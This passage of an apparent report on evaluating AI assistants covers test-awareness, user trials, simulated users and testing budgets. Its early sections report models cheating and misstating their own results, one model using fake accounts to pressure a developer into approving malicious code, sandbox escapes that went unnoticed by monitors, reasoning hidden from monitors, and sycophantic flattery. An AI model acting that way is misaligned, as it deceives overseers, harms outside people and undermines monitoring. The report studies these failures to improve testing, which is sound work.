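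This was a few days' work on a single added line, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker could be well below its cheating rate in ordinary work. Scaling that score up by the same factor of nearly five would give about 20%, though this is only an illustration because we don't know how often the model recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

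The same investigation shows that quick checks by people can miss failures too. When the automated grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice skimmed them and at first thought the flags were false alarms, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that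 its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will always behave well when it suspects a test, or dismiss a failure because the model thought nobody involved was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence. Good behaviour is just as hard to explain. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

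Researchers can sometimes detect that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but models are increasingly able to reason without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability might also recognise a test without leaving any written sign of it.

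Monitoring after release can catch failures that tests missed, but it is also getting harder. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

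### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's evaluations built from real traffic, which date from late 2025, address both unrealistic inputs and models' suspicion that they are being tested. In the version Williams and colleagues describe, an unreleased model writes the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The topics reflect actual use, and real users' messages contain fewer clues that the model is in a test.

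The forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour were useful but rough, generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. If the airline used this method and predicted ten unauthorised refunds per 100,000 conversations, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 50, allowing for an error of up to five times in either direction. The airline would know that the failure was rare, but not whether the rate was within a limit of 20. Comparing two versions may be more reliable than either forecast alone, because both versions answer the same messages and some of the errors will affect them equally.

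This method might have caught the sycophantic update, because real traffic would have included people asking for personal advice. Someone comparing the two versions' replies would have had a good chance of noticing that the new one agreed more often. But an automated grader that predicted users' approval would have favored the new version, as the A/B test did. The method also generates only one new reply in each stored conversation, and an older model wrote the earlier ones, so it can't show how a person's mood would change over an hour of flattery.

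A company launching its first assistant has no such conversations to reuse. The airline could start with transcripts of customers talking to its human staff, but people may ask a program for different things, word their requests differently, and trust its answers more or less than a person's. To find out, the airline has to let some customers use the assistant.

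## What do studies with many users reveal that other methods do not?

Customers decide what to tell the airline's assistant and what to do with its answer, and the company can't script either decision in a test set. A usability test with five customers would reveal some of the resulting problems, but not whether customers in general are better off with the assistant than without it. Finding that out takes a larger trial with a comparison group, and researchers have run good ones on medical advice and laboratory work.

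### Medical advice with and without a patient

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do about an imagined illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They also agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

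Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

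The models did very well when they received the whole scenario and no person was involved. People who used them did not.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the models' users, which implies a rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

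Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see where they went wrong. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, the model recommended both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

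The larger loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

A small user test would probably have exposed most of these breakdowns, since 30 transcripts were enough to find them. But it could not have shown that people using the models did worse than the control group, because with five people per group, the expected result is about two correct answers in each group.

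Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without users would have predicted the outcome. They gave the models 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. For several combinations of model and scenario, the benchmark score was above 80% and the users' score was below 20%.

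Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how people would do. In 300 conversations, a language model played the patient and consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice the human rate, but people did no better on the scenarios where simulated patients did well. For the course of action, the two sets of scores were weakly related. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people scored only two or three points higher.

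The gap between models and users is partly an artefact of the test, because when tested alone, the models received a complete written case that no patient would type. The participants were not ill or frightened, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. All three models are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would do better too.

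### Novices in a laboratory

A model can also look more dangerous than it is, because its users may achieve less than its knowledge suggests. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and many researchers feared that these models would help untrained people make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

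The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

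The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and hardly any did.

| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

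If the forecast for the AI group had been right, about 21 of its 77 members would have succeeded. The result is much less informative about how much AI helps. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

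Other outcomes suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six fewer days. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

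The participants' records help explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices could not easily recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos, unlike text, show how to handle cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced it would have helped them.

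In both trials, model-only tests led people to expect too much from a person using the model, which hid a failure in medicine and exaggerated a danger in biology. The biology result will quickly become outdated, because most of the trial used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and stronger models are more likely to help a novice. People with more practice using models are also more likely to benefit from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

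### Three kinds of test on the same applications

Neither trial included red teaming, which NIST compared with fixed prompts and ordinary use in the pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: planning travel, planning meals and discussing television series without spoilers (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

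The meal planner's fixed prompts were eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian and for someone with a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to make the planner suggest forbidden ingredients. Field testers used it to plan a meal for their own diet and preferences.

The online red-teaming exercise enrolled 457 people (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). NIST's published example scores come from a much smaller group. For these, 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers rated the three example applications, and experts annotated 196 sessions (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). The pilot's field test was therefore closer in size to a traditional usability test than to the large tests NIST had envisaged.

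| Risk score, 0 to 10 | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators' part | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – users' part | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Annotators judged the conversations, for example on whether the application had broken its rules, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted all the answers to the same scale and combined them, mostly by averaging. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. A higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work reliably as intended.

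Each kind of test produced the highest score for a different application. Without the fixed prompts, the meal planner's overall score would have dropped from 6.30 to 3.39. Without field testing, the TV guide's would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55. A team using only fixed prompts would have seen hardly any risk in the travel planner.

Some of these differences arise because the tests used different questions. Annotators answered the same five questions for every kind of test, so averaging only those gives a fairer comparison. The fixed prompts still score lowest for the travel planner (0.72, against 3.04 for red teaming and 2.13 for field testing) and highest for the meal planner (6.30, against 3.41 and 2.84). For the TV guide, field testing drops to 2.88, below red teaming at 3.74, so the TV guide's high field-test score came largely from the users' own answers.

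The table is not a valid ranking of the applications because each did a different task. The meal planner, for example, may have scored worse than the travel planner because its prompts were harder. NIST (2025) says that comparisons between the columns are not meaningful. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, and the meal planner's 6.30 is based on a small sample.

Field testers rated the travel and meal planners more favourably than annotators did, but rated the TV guide less favourably. The TV guide's score of 5.00 corresponds to the middle answer on a seven-point scale, so its typical user was lukewarm. The same users typically reported no spoilers, while annotators gave rule-breaking in these sessions a risk score of 3.26. The rules also forbade the application from withholding harmless information, but the users' question about spoilers did not cover this. An application that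 withheld too much could therefore have produced both the users' reports and the annotators' score.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap between the meal planner's scores on fixed prompts and in field testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask. If the first is right, the field test's low score reflects missed faults, and if the third is right, the fixed prompts' high score is close to a false alarm. The pilot is too small to show which explanation is right. In 15% of the initial judgements that reached the question of whether an application had broken its rules, even the annotators could not decide.

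### Simulated users in place of recruited ones

A language model that plays the customer costs far less than a recruited person and is available at any hour. TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark with the flawed airline tasks, already uses such a simulator. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

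The simulators made the agent's work easier. They tended to supply every detail at the start, while people gave less information at a time. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages. For example, a simulated airline customer might open with her name, booking code and flight number, while a real one might write "my flight's cancelled" and the agent would have to ask for the rest.

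Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated and real customers even when the rates differ widely on particular groups of tasks. They chose 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks so that GPT-4o's success rate with a simulated customer was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, with three tasks at each level. The simulated average was therefore 50%, fairly close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with people in the United States. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks at the 60% level. Across all levels, the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

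Chance probably explains part of this gap. The simulated rates came from five runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five. If tasks are chosen by these results, some of the apparent failures will likely succeed when retried. A fair comparison would have required rerunning the simulator after choosing the tasks.

The differences between groups are harder to attribute to chance. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. A simulator that always writes in the same style would not reveal which groups the agent serves badly.

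Simulated conversations can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the main source was the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. An airline that tested only with simulated users might keep improving how its agent uses the booking system when customers need the agent to ask clearer questions.

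Zhou and colleagues found no reliable relationship, for most families of models, between how capable a model is and how realistically it plays a customer. A prompt they wrote from their findings about real customers made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human, but lowered its overall score for similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

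Tests with current models have had mixed results. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

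Luna's objections depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' objections did. When challenged, Luna objected 21% of the time if the assistant's position was judged correct and 49% of the time if it was judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Luna sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Testing for sycophancy with Luna would therefore reveal little about whether an assistant gives in to someone who is stubborn and wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded to challenges much more like people do, but they pushed back far too often. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did all the labelling, and another judge found almost no difference between Luna and real users.

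The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.7, where 1 would mean the same ranking, which is good enough for a rough comparison of assistants. This result is compatible with the poor result for simulated patients, because predicting which assistant people will prefer is easier than predicting which symptom a worried person will forget to mention.

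Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. If the ranking changes, the team knows not to trust the simulated one. The human sessions also help a team that wants to find failures rather than rank products, because they show what customers leave out, and the team can build those omissions into later simulations.

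### Slow results, rare harms and unnoticed ones

Bean et al. and Hong et al. each collected data for about eight weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the laboratory trial, and the researchers added them to it. The medical trial finished in October 2024 but was not published until February 2026, when few people would have chosen the models it tested. A company can act on its own results sooner, but it may still finish studying one version after customers have moved to the next.

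Even a trial with hundreds of people reveals little about rare harms. If a particular harm never occurs in 600 conversations, its rate could still be up to 0.5%, by the rule of three. Comparing two versions takes even more data. If a new version doubled the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 conversations, the airline would need about 23,500 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. Red teaming is a much cheaper way to find out whether the harm can happen at all.

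Users also can't report a harm they don't notice. Someone with a bleed around the brain who is told to lie down may be grateful for the advice, just as many ChatGPT users liked the flattering update. In ARIA, field testers had not yet travelled anywhere when they had to say whether the travel planner had given them false information. When people played the customers in TAU-bench, they rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the software had scored as failures. Some of them were probably right, because the benchmark has faulty answer keys. But customers can't see the database, so others may have believed an agent that claimed to have done what they asked.

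Both large trials avoided this problem by measuring something other than satisfaction. Bean and colleagues compared people's decisions with those of doctors, and Hong and colleagues tested the samples participants produced. The airline could likewise compare customers' beliefs about their refunds with its payment records, and contact some customers again after the money should have arrived.

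## What does each confirmed failure cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Asking customers weeks later whether their refunds arrived takes staff time, and so does every other way of finding failures. To compare methods on price, a team can divide everything it spends on a method by the number of confirmed, distinct failures that the method yields:

Cost per failure = (set-up + *n* × unit cost + reports × checking cost) / confirmed distinct failures

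Here *n* is the number of evaluators, users or test runs. Claims that a method is cheap often leave out one of these terms, usually the one for checking.

### What usability budgets leave out

Nielsen recorded the hours for one inspection, in which eleven evaluators examined a prototype of a telephone company's internal system and found 44 problems. They spent 11 hours looking at the interface, but the whole project took 105 hours because of the preparation, briefings, observers, write-ups and severity ratings. At $100 an hour, that came to $10,500. Four technicians then tried the same prototype in a user test that cost $2,250. They ran into 17 of the 44 problems and four new ones.

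| What the team counts | Cost | Problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection: everything reported | $10,500 | 44 | $239 |
| Inspection: only problems that users also had | $10,500 | 17 | $618 |
| User test: everything observed | $2,250 | 21 | $107 |
| User test: only new problems | $2,250 | 4 | $563 |
| User test with no inspection before it (estimate) | $4,650 | 21 | $221 |

The fairest comparison is probably $239 for inspection with $221 for the user test, which is close to a tie. Even that may favor the user test, because the observers already knew which problems to look for. Comparing $239 with $563 makes inspection look better, while comparing $107 with $618 makes user tests look better. The $618 probably overstates the cost of inspection, since four users can't reveal every problem. A flaw that slows people down by a tenth of a second is invisible in a small test, but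 it can be expensive when thousands of people use the system every day.

Nielsen's better-known figures are for a whole project. He cut a published usability budget from $128,330 to $65,330. The largest savings came from not using a video laboratory ($17,600), building prototypes with free software ($16,000) and testing three users instead of five ($11,520). He added $3,000 for an expert to help with a heuristic evaluation. The figures don't include how many problems each version of the project would find. The cheaper version costs less per problem only if it finds more than 51% as many problems as the full one.

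Lauesen and Musgrove doubt that inspection takes less time than user testing when both methods are kept simple. They estimate that, for an early design, a test with three users takes 11 hours of staff time and an inspection by two evaluators takes 11.5. The inspection figure includes 2.5 hours for a developer who introduces the system and listens to the findings. Without the developer, inspection takes 9 hours, less than the user test. Adding the users' own time, about four hours, raises the user test to 15. Neither total includes finding the participants or evaluators, or the several hours it can take to fill a mock-up with realistic data for users. At Hewlett-Packard, where the user test took 199 hours, the specialists' inspection found far more severity per hour, so the ranking depends heavily on how elaborate each method is.

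### Merging reports and repairing false problems

When several evaluators inspect a system, someone has to merge their lists of problems. Cockton and Woolrych found that this takes time and skill even when everyone uses the same report form, and that a meeting to agree on priorities can cancel out the savings of a cheap method. In CUE-4, Musgrove had to compare about 600 reports with a growing list of problems. If each report took her five minutes, which is probably too low, the merging took 50 hours. At Nielsen's rate of $100 an hour, that would add $34 to the cost of each of the 145 distinct problems.

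Cockton and Woolrych note that planning and analyzing user tests generally take longer than running the sessions, so testing ten users may cost only slightly more than testing five. They suggest looking for savings in planning and analysis as well. For example, some clients do part of the planning themselves and send developers to watch the sessions.

A false alarm costs far more if nobody catches it. Nielsen assumed that developers would need 400 hours to repair half of the 44 problems, or about 18 hours each. At $100 an hour, a needless repair would waste about $1,800, nearly eight times the cost of finding a problem by inspection. Lauesen and Musgrove believe that correcting all the false problems from an early inspection costs much more than the inspection could save.

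Checking a failure report before making a repair is worthwhile if the check costs less than the repair's cost multiplied by the chance that the report is false. If a reliable check costs $100 and the repair costs $1,800, checking saves money on average when more than one report in 18 is false. Rewording an AI assistant's instructions may take only minutes, but the new wording can change unrelated answers, so the cost of a needless repair includes another round of testing.

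### What AI tests cost now

Large agent evaluations have become expensive. The 21,730 agent runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks is roughly $800 (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026). One pass through a commonly used set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars, and a set with longer tasks can cost more than $2,200 (*EarlyEval*, 2026). A single long simulation in *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying world events, cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another.

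The price of testing depends mostly on the agent. Running one agent on TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, the closest match to the airline's assistant, cost between $0.31 and $180, or about $0.006 to $3.60 per conversation. A more expensive agent isn't always better. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that the cost of a sample of tasks may not match the cost of a full run, so a team should be careful about estimating its bill from a small trial.

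Running every test eight times to measure reliability would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Methods for reducing that bill suit ranking agents better than finding failures. One method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking. But it also removes the tasks that agents almost always pass, where rare failures might occur. *EarlyEval* shortens runs by predicting their outcomes early, so it could miss an agent that books the right flight and then reveals another passenger's details in its last message.

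Checking the results can cost more than running the tests. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, cost about $8,000 to run on 20 papers with OpenAI's o1. Grading the results cost $1,320 with a small model, but would have cost about $16,600 with o1. In *FutureSim*, a model matched agents' answers to possible outcomes for less than half a cent per query. Deciding whether an assistant misled a customer about a refund is more like grading PaperBench than matching answers.

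Prices for human work vary just as widely:

- **Freelance inspectors.** Zhong and colleagues paid five designers $150 in total to inspect the rental app, and the designers found 76 accepted problems, at about $2 each. That leaves out the researchers' work of merging and checking the reports. An expert in medicine or network security would cost far more.
- **Expert red-teamers.** If the 40 researchers in the NIST exercise had each charged $1,200 a day, an assumed rate, their two days would have cost $96,000, or $691 for each of the 139 findings. If every three findings shared one weakness, the price per failure mode would be about $2,070.
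- **Investigators.** Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one contractor carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about a multi-day hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. At the same assumed rate, three people cost $18,000 a week.
- **Contests.** The prompt-injection contest offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted about 272,000 attempts, or 15 cents per attempt. Divided among the 27 attack strategies that the organisers identified, the prizes come to about $1,500 per strategy. Running the platform and judging the attempts cost extra.
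- **User trials.** The laboratory trial had 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions, up to 23,868 hours in total. At an assumed $15 an hour, participants' time alone would cost about $358,000.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the decline at about 47% per quarter. The decline is faster when a level of performance is new and slows to about 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

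The airline may not get the full benefit. It has to test the model its customers will use, so if it upgrades to a stronger model every year, its price per conversation could stay the same or rise. Cheaper models also don't reduce the hours people spend checking reports.

### A worked budget

In an example with invented figures, the airline hires four experts for a day at $1,200 each. They file 60 reports, and an engineer spends an hour checking each one, which costs $100. Half the reports describe real, distinct failures. The airline also considers an automated suite that costs $6,000 to set up and $1,000 to run. It flags 40 possible failures, which cost $100 each to check, and 15 are real.

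| | Experts | Suite, first version | Suite, next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Experts' fees or test runs | $4,800 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking | $6,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost per failure | $360 | $733 | $333 |

The experts cost half as much per failure on the first version. On the next version, the suite is slightly cheaper if it finds as many failures, because the airline has already paid for the set-up. If model prices fell 13-fold in the meantime, the test runs would cost $77 instead of $1,000, but the cost per failure would fall only from $333 to $272.

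The $333 excludes set-up, so the airline should use it only once the suite exists and that money has been spent. When deciding whether to build the suite, the airline should include the set-up, which adds $400/*k* to the cost of each failure when spread over *k* versions. The suite's average cost per failure then doesn't fall to the experts' $360 until the fifteenth version.

To see the effect of false alarms, let *v* be validity, the share of reports that are real. Each confirmed failure requires 1/*v* checks on average, so with $100 checks the formula becomes:

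Cost per failure = (set-up + fees or runs) / confirmed failures + $100/*v*

| Share of false reports | Experts | Suite, first version | Suite, next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $285 | $592 | $192 |
| 50% | $360 | $667 | $267 |
| 62.5% | $427 | $733 | $333 |
| 80% | $660 | $967 | $567 |
| 90% | $1,160 | $1,467 | $1,067 |

On the first version, the experts would cost less per confirmed failure than the suite's $733 unless their false alarms rose from 50% to about 83% of reports. Even with no false alarms, the suite would still cost more than the experts, at $567 per failure, because set-up alone accounts for $400.

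On the next version, a small change in false alarms can change which method is cheaper. If the suite flags 45 possible failures instead of 40 and still finds 15 real ones, its cost rises to $367 and the experts are cheaper again. The experts are also cheaper if their own false-alarm rate falls below about 42%. So a team that hasn't measured its false-alarm rates can't know which method is cheaper at this stage.

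The cost per failure depends as much on the yield. Each expert in the example finds 7.5 failures a day, compared with about 24 for each inspector at Hewlett-Packard and 1.7 for each red-teamer at the NIST event. If the experts found 1.7 a day and half their reports were false, they would cost about $890 per failure, more than the suite did on the first version. The suite is likely to find fewer failures after the airline has repaired the ones it found. With the same false-alarm rate, it has to find at least 11 in the next version to stay below $360 per failure. The experts would find fewer in a repaired version too, although they can look in new places.

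### An order for spending

At these costs, it makes sense to start with inspection. Experts need little set-up, and they can find failures that nobody has named. An automated test needs a definition of failure, so building the suite first means spending its $6,000 on guesses. Once experts have named a failure, software can measure how often it occurs and check every later version for it. Tests for named failures can also be narrower, which should lower the cost of checking.

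Sessions with customers are the most expensive source of evidence, so the airline should use them only to learn what people leave out, misunderstand or do with an answer, which the other methods can't show. The team should fix known faults before these sessions so that customers don't get stuck on them.

With $30,000, the airline could spend $10,800 on the experts and $11,000 on a suite that tests the failures they found. After making repairs, it could spend $5,000 on running the suite again. The remaining $3,200 would cover watching eight customers, at an assumed $400 each, including recruitment and analysis.

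The team shouldn't commit all the money in advance, though. It could hire two experts first and use the overlap between their lists to decide whether to hire the other two. If the lists are nearly the same, the money may be better spent on another method, because the two experts could share blind spots.

Nielsen's case shows that switching from inspection to user testing can find more problems for the same money. After 11 evaluators, he calculated that another $2,250 of inspection would find about 1.1 more problems, at roughly $2,000 each. A user test for the same amount found four, at $563 each. The inspection estimate comes from the simple discovery formula, which tends to underestimate how many problems late evaluators find, but inspection would have to find nearly four times as many as predicted to match the user test. Nielsen and Landauer calculated the optimum numbers of evaluators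 and users separately, so those numbers don't show which method to spend more on.

### When to change the order

A company with an existing product should start with its customer transcripts, because they already exist. Software can search them for known failures while experts read a random sample for new ones. If the company also has a test suite, it should run the suite on each new version before hiring anyone. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on evaluations of known kinds of misbehaviour, and a day of open-ended inspection would have been a poor substitute for those evaluations.

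For a product that gives medical advice, leaving user testing until last would be a serious mistake. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better alone than the people who used them, so a team that spent most of its budget on experts and automated tests would have been improving the part that already worked. A small user test therefore belongs at the start of such a project, alongside the first inspection. Measuring whether users are better off than a comparison group can wait until the worst faults are fixed.

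The order also fails when experts notice something but can't name it. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but automating tests only for named failures would have produced no test for sycophancy. The airline should keep a few hundred dollars to investigate vague complaints. At TAU-bench prices, 200 paired conversations with the old and new versions would cost about $2.50 to $1,440 in model fees, and someone would also have to read them.

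Some failures are too rare for a person to find by chance. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers that appeared only after thousands of samples, and a human expert can't repeat a request that often. For such failures, automated search has to come first, with experts reading what it finds. This order may make sense for more kinds of failure as automated red-teamers get better at exploring without a specified goal.

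### When severity should outweigh the count

Cost per failure gives a data leak and a clumsy greeting the same weight. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and reveals another passenger's booking in one of every 10,000. If each leak costs $5,000 to put right, the leaks cost $50,000 a month. A second failure, misreading a date format, occurs in one conversation in 100 and costs $1 of staff time, or $1,000 a month. A red-teamer who charges $10,000 and finds only the leak has a cost per failure of $10,000. For the same money, the experts would find 27 failures at $360 per failure, but if those were all like the date format, repairing them would save $27,000 a month, compared with $50,000 for repairing the leak.

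A team should therefore divide its budget according to severity whenever the plausible harms differ by more than the methods' prices do. Evaluators disagree a lot about severity, but the team needs only a rough distinction between failures that waste a few minutes and those that expose personal data, lose large sums or injure someone.

A monthly saving is also the wrong measure for harms that the airline can't undo or compensate for. The airline can instead set a maximum acceptable rate for these harms and pay for enough tests to show that the assistant stays below it. By the rule of three, a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent conversations without a failure. At TAU-bench prices, running them would cost between $186 and $108,000, not including the cost of checking the results. If every conversation passed, the cost per confirmed failure would be undefined, but the airline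 would have learned that the assistant meets the limit. If the tests are too expensive, the airline can require a person to approve any action that could cause such harm.
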